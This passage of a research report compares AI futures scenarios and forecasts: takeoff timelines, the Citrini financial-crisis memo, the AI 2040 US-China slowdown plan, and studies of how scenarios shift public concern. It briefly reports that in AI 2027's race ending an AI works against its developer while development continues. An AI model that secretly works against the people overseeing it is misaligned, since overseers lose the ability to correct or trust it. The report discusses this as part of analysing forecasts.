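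Kokotajlo found it striking that forecasts from task length, uplift and company revenue gave nearly the same date. The agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, since the same person chose the inputs for all three, and the team acknowledges that it may have leaned towards its existing views. Brendan Halstead, another member, gives a 60% chance of an automated coder by January 2030 and 80% by January 2035, assuming that AI develops as fast as is technically possible, without governments slowing it down. The team also now allows for the time needed to train a new model before an improvement takes effect, which makes the fastest takeoffs less likely. In February 2026 Kwa published a simpler model with eight inputs, which predicted that AI would do 99% of AI research and development by about 2032.

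### Three disputes beneath rival forecasts

Some forecasts disagree because they are about different things. In one survey of AI researchers, the median date for machines that outperform people at every task was 2047, but for the full automation of labour it was 2116. Sarma and colleagues find that experts still disagree after agreeing on definitions, and trace the remainder to three disputes. (Their team had language models draft most of the report, with people directing and checking the work.)

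One dispute is whether current methods can produce general intelligence. Supporters of scaling point out that performance has improved predictably as developers increased computing power and data by many orders of magnitude. Critics such as the computer scientist Yann LeCun reply that language models lack an internal model of the world and cannot plan properly, so further scaling will not produce general intelligence. On a pessimistic version of this view, such systems could not invent their own replacement either, which would prevent a takeoff from starting. Higher test scores alone won't settle the dispute, because both sides expect them. Sarma and colleagues would check whether models from training runs costing $10 billion or more can handle problems unlike anything in their training.

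Experts also disagree about how fast capable AI would spread through the economy. ChatGPT reached 100 million users in two months, but signing up for a chatbot is much easier than reorganising a hospital to use AI. This dispute is the hardest to settle in advance, because productivity figures would be weak if AI mattered little, but could also be weak in the early years of a technology that later mattered enormously.

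The remaining dispute is over how abrupt the gains will be once AI can do AI research. Those who expect a gradual takeoff think AI will speed up research slightly, then modestly, then dramatically, with visible effects at each stage. Others think a laboratory could make years of progress in months before outsiders notice. A third group expects shortages of chips, data or ideas to hold progress back for a decade or more even after research is automated. The most useful evidence would be the share of AI research that AI performs, and AI companies hold most of that information.

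Treating these disputes separately helps readers analyze a scenario. In Transformation Economy, current methods greatly improve AI capabilities and firms adopt AI quickly, but there is no takeoff. AI 2027 describes a takeoff followed by rapid adoption. None of the five British scenarios describes a takeoff inside laboratories while the rest of the economy changes slowly, although some experts find that combination especially worrying because outsiders would see little of it.

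### The case for AI as a normal technology

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor make the best-known argument that change will be slow in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They count electricity as a normal technology, so "normal" does not mean minor. They expect AI to transform the economy, but over decades and through institutions that people continue to run.

The case for gradual change is strongest when it assumes that models will become very capable. A new model does nothing for a hospital until someone builds a product around it, and the product changes little until the hospital reorganises its work. These steps happen at different speeds. When factories first got electricity, many owners replaced one large steam engine with one large motor and gained little. The big gains came after owners redesigned their buildings around many small motors, which took decades.

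Some of the delay comes from the time it takes to gain real-world experience. If doctors need five years to learn whether a treatment prevents relapse, an AI that thinks a thousand times faster still has to wait five years. Where mistakes can kill people, as in driving or surgery, organisations must gain experience slowly to do so safely. This reasoning also casts doubt on the takeoff, because AI may need that kind of experience to become better at running a company or a ministry, and research inside a data centre cannot supply it.

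Adoption figures fit this picture so far. According to the Government Office for Science, about a quarter of British firms used AI in 2026, and fewer than a third of employees in those firms did. Researchers in Denmark found almost no effect on the labour market up to early 2024. The British office's high-adoption scenarios explicitly assume that AI will become much cheaper than an employee for the same job.

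Unlike steam engines and motors, however, AI agents can help with their own installation. They can read a firm's manuals, rewrite its old software and train its staff, so the history of electricity may be a poor guide to the later stages. Slow adoption also offers little protection against some systemic risks. Criminal groups can adopt AI quickly because they have no procurement rules or liability lawyers, and in Open Frontier the quick adopters attack the slow ones. Narayanan and Kapoor's view is therefore a better argument against sudden mass unemployment than against the cyberattacks in that scenario.

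### What the evidence of late 2026 supports

Claims of a slowdown became harder to defend in November 2026. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, Pachocki (2026) published OpenAI's record of pretraining loss, which measures how badly a model predicts text before any further training. The record covers 13 models since GPT-3.5, tested on OpenAI code they had not seen. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, written for METR, Cotra and Denain (2026) calculated that the loss fell by 0.022 a year until February 2026 and has fallen by 0.156 a year since then, about seven times as fast. If the loss is measured in natural logarithms, the probability that a model gives to the correct next piece of text used to rise by about 2% a year and now rises by about 17%.

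In *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, Raschka (2026) argues that the figures confirm pre-training has not reached its limit. That seems right, and it counts against scenarios in which developers have already run out of useful data. It does not rule out Slow Burn, in which the slowdown comes after 2028.

The cause of the acceleration is less clear. In *gw's Shortform*, the forum user gw (2026) argues that OpenAI had failed to enlarge its pretraining for two years and then applied two years of ordinary human research at once. The steep line would then show the company catching up. This explanation is worth taking seriously because the data come from one company and the steep part covers less than a year.

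Loss also leaves out much of what makes a model useful. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, notes that loss does not depend on reinforcement learning. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, notes that OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 had about the same loss but capability scores of 127 and 149. Scores that combine many tests do not show the 2026 break seen in the loss data. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) reports METR's tentative explanation for the gap between loss and capability scores, which is that models differ in how well they use long outputs to work through a problem.

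Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* finds that progress sped up on three of four measures, including Epoch's own Capabilities Index, around the time companies introduced reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering. Progress was steady on the fourth, which tests models on unusual programming problems with only five attempts and no outside tools. Companies have not focused their training on this kind of test, so progress may have sped up mainly in the areas they trained for.

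The most direct evidence for the feedback loop comes from inside Anthropic. In November METR published its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports METR's findings that capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times, that AI probably accounted for most of the increase, and that METR saw no bottleneck that would prevent a further increase. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) concludes that Anthropic has crossed its own threshold for "dramatic acceleration" and that simply extending the trend would lead to superintelligence within a year.

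Those figures allow a rough comparison with AI 2027. If chips contribute half of normal progress and AI caused the whole speed-up, doubling the overall pace requires an AI R&D multiplier of 3, since (3 + 1) / 2 = 2. The multiplier in the story reaches 3 in January 2027, so Anthropic would be about three months ahead of it. But the range of 1.3 to 3 corresponds to multipliers from 1.6 to 5, which the story reaches between early 2026 and the spring of 2027, so Anthropic could be well behind the story or well ahead of it. Outsiders also cannot check the estimate properly, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, and METR says that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations.

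In *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, the blogger nostalgebraist suggests that Anthropic's recent speedup may be a one-time boost from large-scale reinforcement learning for reasoning, rather than a feedback loop driven by coding agents. On Epoch's index, OpenAI's progress roughly doubled in speed in 2024, when coding agents were too weak to have caused it. Anthropic's did the same only in late 2025, perhaps because it adopted this kind of training later. If the boost was one-time, Anthropic's progress should stay at its new speed in 2027, whereas a feedback loop should make it speed up again as the agents improve.

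All of this concerns models and laboratories, so it does little to settle the dispute about adoption. It also doesn't settle whether AI can take over the parts of research that can't be graded automatically. METR tested models on some of these for its latest update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that models did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. The models also designed new tests of AI, but METR's researchers found none of them useful.

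## What do scenarios assume about how institutions respond?

In CitriniResearch's *The Consequences of Abundant Intelligence* (2026), AI takes over much of America's office work, and by June 2028 unemployment has reached 10.2% and the country is in a financial crisis. In the AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, only 8% of Americans have jobs by 2036–37, yet most people feel far richer than they did a decade earlier. The economy grows much faster in *AI 2040*, but growth alone would not support people without wages. The government in that scenario pays everyone a share of the proceeds, while Congress in the CitriniResearch scenario is still arguing about how to respond.

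Scenario writers handle institutional responses in one of three ways. Some leave the response out so that readers can add their own. Others assume it will be weak or that a race will override it, as the AI Futures Project did in AI 2027. A few prescribe the response they want and work out what would follow.

### Leaving the response out

The Government Office for Science left new UK policy out of its 2030 scenarios, which makes it easier to see where a department's own plan would fail. Suppose the Treasury wanted to fund retraining with a tax on wages. In the Transformation Economy scenario, the scheme would run short of money just as demand for it peaked, because job losses would increase demand for retraining while shrinking the tax base. A scenario that already included a successful policy response would hide this flaw.

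The exclusion applies only to Britain. In Augmented Growth, for instance, allied countries agree on safety standards. The scenarios therefore show a British government that does nothing new for four years while other governments act. This is useful for a test but odd as a picture of the future.

When departments test their policies separately, the combined results can mislead because each test assumes that the other departments do nothing. If three departments plan to pay for their schemes with the same tax on AI companies, each scheme passes its test even though the government has promised the same money three times.

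### The Citrini memo

CitriniResearch, a small investment research firm, published the scenario best known as "The 2028 Global Intelligence Crisis" on 22 February 2026 with the investor Alap Shah, who had suggested the idea. It is written as a memo to investors dated 30 June 2028, and its preface calls it a scenario, not a prediction.

The trouble starts in business software, where by 2026 AI can copy enough of a typical product that customers demand discounts or build their own version. ServiceNow, a real company that charges by the number of users, also loses revenue because customers who cut 15% of their staff cancel 15% of their licences. ServiceNow then cuts its own staff and spends the savings on AI, and other threatened companies do the same.

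In the memo, companies keep investing in AI when sales are weak because it saves them more on staff than it costs. Normally, weak sales would make them invest less, which would slow automation. One company used to spend $100 million a year on staff and $5 million on AI, and now spends $70 million on staff and $20 million on AI. Its AI budget has quadrupled, but its total spending on the two has fallen from $105 million to $90 million, so a recession gives it more reason to buy AI.

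Laid-off professionals then spend less. A product manager who earned $180,000 ends up driving for Uber for $45,000, and people like her push down the pay of existing drivers. In the memo, a 2% fall in white-collar employment cuts discretionary spending by 3–4%. White-collar workers account for about 75% of that spending, so if a typical 2% of them stopped spending, the direct loss would be only 1.5%. The rest must come from job losses among the highest paid and from workers who save more because they fear losing their jobs. Fear is therefore an important part of the mechanism, and a government could reduce it by credibly promising support.

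In Citrini's scenario, a recession begins in the first half of 2027, and the financial system makes it worse. Private lenders had funded buyouts of software companies on the assumption that customers would keep renewing. Zendesk, which sells customer-service software, defaults on a $5 billion loan. Much of the lenders' money came from life insurers, whose regulators now demand more capital, so the insurers must raise money or sell assets in a falling market. After a crash in November 2027, investors start to worry about $13 trillion of home loans, including loans to borrowers with excellent records whose salaries may not last. By June 2028 the S&P 500, an index of large American companies, is 38% below its October 2026 peak. If mortgages fail too, Citrini expects the index's fall to approach the 57% drop of the 2008 crisis.

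This is systemic risk in the broad sense. "Each company's individual response was rational," the memo's fictional narrator writes. "The collective result was catastrophic."

CitriniResearch describes the loop as having "no natural brake". Whether it has one depends on how large each round of losses is compared with the one before. In an invented example, layoffs cost households $100 billion in wages, and lower spending then costs them another $60 billion, then $36 billion, and so on, for a total of 100 / (1 − 0.6) = $250 billion. If benefits replaced half of the lost income, and so halved the knock-on effect, the total would be 100 / (1 − 0.3), or about $143 billion. The losses grow without limit only if each round is at least as large as the one before. But in the memo, AI keeps improving, so employers keep laying off more workers. Citrini thinks the usual tools would fail because benefits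 and interest-rate cuts weaken the knock-on effect but don't stop the new layoffs.

### What the memo leaves out and its critics assume

The Citrini memo mentions interest-rate cuts, bond purchases by the central bank and automatic stabilisers, which are benefits and tax changes that support incomes in a recession without a new law. It treats these measures as insufficient because unemployment benefits are designed for people who will soon find similar work. In the scenario, federal revenue is also 12% below projections because most of it comes from taxes on people's earnings. Congress considers paying displaced workers, partly from a tax on AI computing, and giving the public a share of AI profits, but both proposals stall in an election year.

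The memo's larger omissions are in the private economy. In its scenario, for example, AI agents cut estate agents' commissions and insurance premiums, but the memo hardly considers what households would do with the money they save. Its critics rely heavily on such effects in their arguments.

| Possible stabiliser | In the Citrini memo | In the rebuttals |
|---|---|---|
| Falling prices | Destroy the profits of middlemen | Raise real incomes, so people spend more elsewhere |
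| Higher profits | Go mostly into more AI | Owners invest them, spend them or pay tax on them |
| Cost of computing | Keeps falling | Rises with demand until people are cheaper for some tasks |
| Government support | Stalls in Congress | Arrives because voters demand it |

The trading firm Citadel Securities replied within days. Its *2026 Global Intelligence Crisis* (2026) opens with data showing that advertisements for software engineers had risen 11% in a year and that daily use of AI at work was stable. These figures show that the crisis had not begun in February 2026, but Citrini had never claimed that it had. More usefully, the paper lists what a lasting collapse in demand would require. Adoption would have to speed up, AI replace nearly all labour, computing expand without limit, investment absorb few of the profits, and governments do nothing.

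Citadel also points out that someone must buy whatever an economy produces, so output cannot keep rising while total demand collapses. The memo is inconsistent on this point, because it has a recession in 2027 but its narrator says of 2028 that "the output is still there". Productivity could rise in a recession, but total output would still be lower. For example, if hours worked fell 6% and output fell 2%, output per hour would rise about 4%. Citadel's argument does not rule out the crash, because output and demand would fall together.

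At the memo's prices, computing costs look unlikely to slow automation much. The memo's AI agent costs $200 a month and does the work of the product manager, who earns $15,000 a month. The agent's price would have to rise more than 75-fold before she was cheaper. Citadel could reasonably dispute the $200, but it gives no estimate of its own for such a job. It expects democracies to change their tax, spending and regulatory policies if displacement threatens, but it doesn't explain in any detail why they would act in time.

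The economist Paul Krugman accepts that AI could destroy whole industries, as streaming destroyed video rental, but in *When Extraterrestrials Attacked the Stock Market* he could think of no case in which this kind of disruption had caused a general economic crisis. People who lose income spend less, while lower prices let everyone else buy more. He allows one exception, that the losers might have large debts and so cut their spending by more than the winners increase theirs, but he sees no evidence for it.

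That exception is the main point in dispute, because the second half of the memo is about debt. Borrowers who made a 20% down payment do not look overextended, but they may be unable to pay their mortgages if their income falls from $180,000 a year to $45,000. Without settling the wider argument, bank regulators could ask lenders how many loans would fail if professional borrowers lost half their income.

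Some commentators take a position in between. *Citadel Securities demolishes viral AI doomsday essay* (Lichtenberg, 2026) describes the "Engels' pause", a period in early industrial Britain when output per person rose but wages stagnated, which the analyst Paul Kedrosky raised as a possible parallel. The pause supports Citrini's claim that growth can bypass workers, but it lasted for decades, so it is a better precedent for slow stagnation than for a crash within two years.

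### Did the memo move share prices?

The memo appeared on a Sunday, and on Monday the Dow Jones index fell by about 800 points. Bloomberg Law's *Wall Street Doesn't Know What to Think About AI Anymore* (2026) suggested that the week's dip might be the first "partly caused by a self-published work of fiction". Krugman also thought the memo might have contributed, but pointed to other reasons for anxiety. The Supreme Court had struck down most of President Trump's tariffs, Trump had imposed new ones, the European Union had suspended work on its trade deal, and investors feared an American attack on Iran.

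One day's fall in an index is not enough to separate these causes. A better test would compare the companies named in the memo, such as DoorDash and American Express, with similar companies that it did not name. If the named companies fell 5% and the others 3%, the memo might explain the extra two percentage points, assuming the named companies had no other bad news. Economists call this an event study. *AI Agents in Financial Markets* (Gong, 2026) applies this method to announcements of new AI agent capabilities and describes the results as exploratory.

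Even a clear result would be hard to interpret. The memo contained no new facts, so traders who sold may have found its reasoning convincing, or they may only have expected other traders to sell.

### Plan A

The AI Futures Project published the scenario AI 2040 in July 2026 and calls its course of action Plan A. Without government action, superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability) would arrive in 2030, but the United States and China agree to slow down, and it arrives in 2040. The team recommends the deal but does not expect it, and intends only the deal's consequences as predictions. Scott Alexander, who wrote some of the text, explains in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* that America is wise "by narrative fiat" while its rivals have to behave believably.

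Under the deal, reached in 2029, both countries declare their data centres, take joint control of the supply of new AI chips, and move existing chips to sites that the other side can inspect. The team estimates that the countries could find 98.5% of existing chips. The two governments then raise a shared limit on AI capabilities until the mid-2030s, when they stop at roughly the level of the best human experts until researchers know how to make more powerful systems safe. Each side can also destroy the other's new data centres, including American ones in Mongolia and Chinese ones in Canada. If the deal collapses, neither country should be able to race ahead with computers it acquired during the slowdown.

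*A short summary of AI 2040 Plan A* describes a plan that requires AI companies to publish how they train their models and what they do in their research data centres. Rivals can then catch up, so the leading companies give up much of their advantage. The plan does not stop AI research completely. The team expects a permanent pause to fall apart within years or decades, and thinks a longer pause gives secret projects more time to succeed.

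Plan A also includes the kind of payment Congress cannot agree on in the Citrini memo. A "citizen's dividend" starts at $25,000 per person in 2033 and reaches $1.6 million in 2035, in dollars adjusted for falling prices. Alexander admits that readers may doubt the political will for such policies. The team answers that trustworthy AI forecasters would help voters and politicians see which policies work, which assumes people would believe the forecasters.

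*AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, a summary of an interview with Daniel Kokotajlo, gives the project team's estimate that something like Plan A has a 5–20% chance of happening. Kokotajlo puts the risk of total catastrophe at about 15% even if it does. Friedman, in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, cites the project's estimate of a 48% chance that the deal would collapse or suffer serious damage within ten years. Combined with the 5–20% estimate, this implies only about a 3–10% chance that such a deal happens and lasts a decade without serious damage.

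### Objections to the deal

Friedman doubts that any terms would suit both sides. Plan A attracts China by giving it access to American research and time to catch up, which Washington would find hardest to accept. Beijing would see a deal that preserved the American lead as containment. Inspections can reveal whether a country is keeping its promise but don't give it a reason to continue. He also argues that the plan gives each country the other's strengths, with Washington suddenly directing private companies as Beijing can and Beijing accepting the kind of outside auditing more familiar in America.

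Mowshowitz's *Introduction for and reactions to Plan A* reports similar doubts, but replies that political deals often look impossible until a crisis makes them necessary. He cites Covid, when governments closed much of the economy for months and handed out trillions of dollars. Covid is good evidence that a frightened government can act quickly, but weaker evidence that rivals can make a deal, because each government could close its own shops without inspections by another.

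*AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* criticises the plan for lacking rules to settle disputes. In the scenario, a Chinese company finds a promising way for AI to learn on the job in 2031. American regulators want to ban it and Chinese regulators do not, so the two presidents bargain, threaten and shout until Xi Jinping gives way. The critic argues that governments would want a better procedure before letting a rival cripple their economy. Nuclear deterrence works partly because radar can detect a launch, whereas experts could disagree for months about whether a training method is dangerous. One of the plan's authors replied that even a loose arrangement would improve on the present, and invited critics to suggest a better one. That reply is partly fair, but a vague agreement would be most likely to fail in this kind of dispute.

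The same critic worries that governments could inspect most of what people do with AI, at a time when almost all business depends on it. The plan allows a worldwide total equivalent to 100,000 Nvidia H100 chips for fully private use, a millionth of what it allows without such privacy. The author who replied said the plan would still work with a much larger private share.

Plan A leaves the AI companies in private hands. A reader of the project's launch post objected that a government that considered AI this dangerous might take them over.

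### What institutions did in 2025 and 2026

American policy in 2025 matched the scenarios' assumption of a race. The Government Office for Science describes a shift from prioritising safety to prioritising growth, with little regulation. Institutions did more in 2026, but mostly on a small scale.

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company had delayed training its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment. Anthropic also paused the general release of new frontier models until its filters against misuse improved. In AI 2027's race ending, OpenBrain continues development despite evidence that its AI is working against it, whereas Amodei said no incident had prompted Anthropic's delay. In December, the AI Futures Project's forecasters estimated that the delay would postpone dangerous capabilities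 by a median of only two to three days. The scenario was too pessimistic about whether a company would slow down, but one company's pause may barely change the outcome.

In December 2026, *The strongest AI bills yet*, published by the AI policy publication Transformer, described three major proposals on frontier AI. Congress had passed none of them. Each would let the government block dangerous models. Most measures in one of them, the SAFE AI Act, would take 18 months to come into force. In the scenario AI 2027, the step from the first superhuman coder to an AI far better than people at everything takes nine months.

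Local voters were more decisive. Political Wire's *Voters Rebuff Data Centers in Nearly Every Ballot Measure* (November 2026) cites a CNBC count of 41 measures in ten states, and the industry lost almost all of them. According to Capital B's *Revolting Against Data Centers* (November 2026), opponents worried about electricity bills, water and air pollution. Scenario writers who concentrate on presidents and chief executives can easily miss this resistance. In the Citrini memo, the largest technology companies keep spending $150–200 billion a quarter on data centres even as the economy deteriorates. Local bans could raise that cost, though some of the construction would probably move elsewhere.

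The United States and China also began to talk. By September, fears of catastrophe had put AI at the top of the agenda for the two leaders' next meeting, according to the Atlantic Council's *Don’t count on Trump and Xi to slow down AI* (2026). In November Trump said he and Xi had agreed on "joint guardrails", and his Treasury secretary said they wanted humans to stay involved in military decisions. jacquesthibs (2026), in *Trump on superintelligence*, notes that China's account of the meeting adds little detail. Days earlier an article in *Qiushi*, the Chinese Communist Party's theory journal, had warned that an "intelligence explosion" could threaten human survival, but it did not call for a slowdown. The article supports Plan A's assumption that Chinese leaders could come to share the team's fears, but it does not answer Friedman's objection that they might understand the danger and still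 refuse the deal.

### Too little response, or too much?

Scenarios that assume an AI race have so far understated how many institutions would act before a disaster, but have been more accurate about how little each action would achieve. Plan A is more likely to overstate the response, because it depends on the two governments opening nearly all their AI computers to inspection from 2029. By late 2026, they had publicly agreed on little more than a phrase.

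The Citrini memo is harder to judge because no government has had to respond to a wave of layoffs like the one it describes. The closest precedent is the pandemic, when Congress passed about $2 trillion of relief in March 2020, before unemployment peaked. In the memo, Congress still has no comprehensive plan seven months after the crash. That seems too pessimistic about emergency payments, but less so about permanent ones, since legislators in 2020 expected most people to return to work. A more believable version might have Congress send cheques in December 2027 and then fail to agree on renewing them, so that the worst of the crisis comes when the payments stop.

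## Do scenarios change what the public and policymakers think and do?

Within a few weeks of its release in April 2025, AI 2027 had drawn almost a million visitors to its website, 166,000 people had watched a podcast interview with two of its authors, and the team had spoken at Harvard and OpenAI. These figures from the AI Futures Project measure how much attention the story got, but not whether anyone grew more worried, understood the danger better or did anything differently.

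Attention, concern, understanding and decisions are easy to confuse because each can lead to the next. Suppose a minister reads the story of the insurers and starts to worry about clerical jobs. She understands the story if she can explain why laying off clerks would hurt mortgage lenders. The story has changed a decision if her department then drops a plan to fund retraining from a tax on wages. But she could worry without understanding the story, or understand it and still conclude that the plan is fine. Researchers have tested attention and concern in controlled experiments, but they know much less about understanding and very little about decisions.

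### Attention

The best evidence on policymakers comes from an experiment in *Narratives and Expert Information in Agenda-Setting* (Schiff and Schiff, 2023). Schiff and Schiff worked with an AI think tank to email more than 7,300 offices of US state legislators about AI policy in late 2021. Some emails told a story, such as that of Robert Williams, whom police wrongly arrested because of facial recognition software. Others offered expert information with a fact sheet, and a control group received only background on the think tank. The researchers counted clicks on the links and sign-ups for a webinar.

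Emails with stories raised engagement among legislators' offices by 34% over the control emails, and emails with expert information raised it by 28%, so the two worked about equally well. If 10 in every 100 offices responded to the control email, about 13 would respond to either of the others. Legislators engaged as much with the ethics of AI as with economic competition. Schiff and Schiff report that offices also engaged more in states that had not yet passed a law on AI, which suggests that a story helps most when the subject is new.

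A click shows only modest attention, and it may have come from a staff member rather than the legislator. The emails also went out a year before ChatGPT, when they competed with fewer messages about AI. The result supports sending legislators a story along with the facts, but it is weak evidence on whether they would read a long scenario set in 2030.

Public attention to AI risk has been hard to hold. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025) reports that searches for "AI extinction" stayed extremely low even after hundreds of researchers and executives signed a statement on that risk in 2023. Searches for "AI regulation" were near zero until August 2025, when newspapers covered suicides that families linked to chatbots. In surveys of about 2,000 people in each of five countries, respondents ranked AI below war, climate change and unemployment as a problem.

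The AI Futures Project predicts that only 4% of Americans will name AI as the country's most important problem in Gallup's 2027 poll, even if AI is dangerously good at hacking by then. It reasons that a high score in this poll is hard to reach, since only 1% of respondents named climate change in one month of 2025, although it worries a great many people. A scenario can therefore be well known even if few people name its subject in the poll.

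### Concern

Short stories about AI harm make people more worried, at least for a few minutes. In a study led by Tabi Ward, 1,794 people in the US, the UK and Australia each read one story about a harm such as deepfakes, biased facial recognition or a chemical weapon designed with AI. Half the versions described a single victim, and the other half used statistics to describe the scale of the problem. *If trying to communicate about AI risks, make it vivid*, a summary of the study, reports that concern rose after every story, and more so after those about a single victim.

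Including a victim added only 0.06 points on the concern scale (p = 0.016). The researchers attribute about 0.04 of that to vividness, because participants rated the single-victim stories as more vivid. But they didn't vary vividness separately, so some other difference between the stories could explain both the vividness and concern ratings. Concern rose after every story, but this is weaker evidence than the comparison between versions because no participants read something unrelated.

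Critics of extinction warnings worry that dramatic futures draw attention away from harms AI already causes. According to *Big bang, low bar*, the editors of *Nature* called such warnings "fearmongering" in 2023 and asked for discussion of actual risks instead. *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) tested the critics' claim in three experiments with 10,800 people in the US and the UK. Participants saw five headlines and their opening lines about existential risks, immediate risks or benefits, while a control group saw none.

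The existential headlines raised people's ratings of AI's capability to cause a catastrophe by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment and by 0.25 in the third. The headlines did not consistently lower concern about present harms. In the second experiment, people who saw them rated the impact of immediate risks 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale, a result just short of significance after correction for multiple testing. This effect did not appear in the third experiment. Whichever headlines they saw, participants considered bias, misinformation and job losses more likely than catastrophe.

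This is good evidence against the idea that people have a fixed amount of worry. It doesn't rule out distraction within institutions. A parliamentary committee can hold only so many hearings a year, and a regulator has only so many staff, so either could neglect present harms even if none of its people cared less about them.

Telling people that the danger is close seems to achieve little by itself. The political scientists Anil Menon and Baobao Zhang surveyed 2,440 American adults in March 2024. According to ScienceBlog, some read forecasts that human-level AI would arrive by 2026, others by 2030 or 2060, and a control group read none. UC Merced's *People Don’t Worry About Losing Jobs to AI* reports that the early dates did not make people significantly more alarmed than the late ones, or much more supportive of new policies. If that holds for longer texts, the date that caused AI 2027 so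 much trouble may have done little to make readers more worried. But a scenario, unlike a bare date, also describes how the change would happen.

A longer encounter with the argument had a larger effect, though in an unusual audience. Kestin and Soares (2026), in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, surveyed people at a Harvard talk based on the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. The 89 people who answered both times put the chance of human extinction or permanent disempowerment at 50.5% on average before the talk and 56.9% after it, assuming that AI companies carried on largely unimpeded. Most people (61%) did not change their answer. Those who knew little about the argument beforehand were the most likely to raise theirs:

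| Earlier familiarity with the argument | People | Raised their estimate | Lowered it | Average change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 points |
| Moderate | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 points |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 points |
| Expert | 10 | 0% | 20% | −4 points |

The audience had chosen to attend a talk with an alarming title, and there was no comparison group. Soares gave the talk and co-wrote both the book and the study. People who have just listened to a speaker for an hour may give the answer he seems to want. The larger rise among newcomers than among experts is more believable than the overall rise, because politeness alone would not obviously affect newcomers more. This pattern also fits the finding about legislators in states without AI laws.

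### One victim or a whole society

Scenario writers who add a victim in response to Ward's result may fail to convey systemic harm. Wrongful arrest and deepfakes have identifiable victims, and the harm to each is representative of the problem. In the story of the insurers, a graduate who can't find a job would make a vivid character, but her story would leave out the fall in tax receipts and the mortgage arrears that make the harm systemic. Readers might well feel sorry for her but see her unemployment as an individual problem that better careers advice could solve.

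The nerve agent story in Ward's study is a partial exception. It was the only story about a hypothetical future and also the most compelling, so a story can be compelling without a real victim. But the harm it described still had a definite culprit and a moment of attack. To learn about diffuse harm, researchers would have to compare a story about one unemployed graduate with an account of the whole chain of causes, then ask readers what caused the damage and how worried they were.

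Worry also doesn't reliably lead people to support a policy. In *The As-If Machine*, Ashkinaze, Zhou and colleagues (2026) built software that asks people about their lives and then helps them write a story in which a distant risk affects them. They tested it on 1,901 people in two experiments, one on cuts to American science funding and one on a cyberattack against satellites. For comparison, some participants read a fixed story on the same subject, and others used the software to write about something unrelated, such as meeting a celebrity.

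The fixed story in the satellite experiment is the closest thing in these studies to an ordinary scenario, because it came from a NATO workshop and described how an attack would disrupt everyday life. Ashkinaze and colleagues compare their software with the fixed stories and with unrelated writing. Subtracting the first difference from the second gives a rough estimate of the fixed stories' effect. The table shows the effects of the software and the fixed stories relative to unrelated writing, in standard deviations.

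| Outcome | Personalised story | Fixed story (by subtraction) |
|---|---|---|
| Science funding: risk feels close | 0.80 | 0.44 |
| Science funding: support for policy | 0.10 | −0.06 |
| Satellites: risk feels close | 0.90 | 0.52 |
| Satellites: support for policy | 0.67 | 0.13 |

If the scores follow a bell curve, the average reader of the NATO scenario felt closer to the risk than about 70% of the people who wrote about something unrelated. The average reader's support for policy was higher than that of only about 55% of them, where 50% would mean no effect. The scenario would have looked like a success if the researchers had measured only closeness.

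The personalised version changed policy views much more for satellites than for science funding. One reason may be that people have already made up their minds about science spending, as participants who knew little about a subject changed their views most. The researchers also replaced two policy questions with seven that were more sensitive, so part of the gap could come from better measurement. AI risk could resemble either topic. In a survey of 11,418 people in the US, Germany and Italy, Boffa, Levi and colleagues (2026) found that AI had not become strongly polarising, which makes it more like satellites. But they also found widespread pessimism about jobs and substantial demand for government action, which leaves less room for a scenario to change views.

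Experimenters have mostly used texts that take a few minutes to read, whereas AI 2027 and its supplements take hours. Some are now using video. *AI Beliefs and Policy Preferences*, a trial registered in June 2026, randomly assigned people to one of three video conditions. Its outcomes include whether participants opt in to training and their views on taxes and regulation. Opting in is better evidence than a rating on a scale because participants have to give something up to do it.

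### Understanding

Boffa and colleagues found that people know little about AI and automation, so scenarios could teach them a lot. The experiments above barely test whether they do. They measure how likely or serious participants think a risk is, and participants can raise both ratings without learning why the harm would happen.

Confidence is a poor measure of how well people understand a risk. After the Harvard talk, people's confidence in their estimates rose by 0.3 points on a five-point scale, and by 0.8 among those who had known only a little about the subject. Kestin and Soares take this as a sign of greater clarity, but an hour with a persuasive speaker could equally have made newcomers surer than they should be. Confidence fell slightly among the experts in the room, which makes this second explanation more plausible.

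Stories that are easy to follow can also mislead people about which risks matter. An academic quoted in *Expert views about missing AI narratives* praised the "wonderful stories" in popular books on superintelligence, but added that a risk that is easy to discuss isn't necessarily the greatest one. Personalised stories have a related weakness. In Ashkinaze and colleagues' experiments, the software supplied most of the concrete detail and causal structure, while participants contributed the first-person view and the emotion, so people may remember how the satellite failure felt but forget how it happened.

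Researchers could directly test what readers take away from scenarios at little expense. They could give readers Transformation Economy and ask them a week later why growth stalls in it, or give them AI 2027 and ask how likely the team behind it thought the plot was. Many readers would probably get the second question wrong, since many have mistaken the year in the title for the team's median forecast.

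### Two disaster films

Films about nuclear war and climate change reached far larger audiences than any AI scenario. In 2004 *The Day After Tomorrow* showed climate change freezing New York within days. Thomas Lowe and colleagues surveyed British cinemagoers before and after the film and found that it made them more concerned about the climate and more motivated to act. But viewers had trouble telling the science from the fiction, and they came to think that extreme events were less likely.

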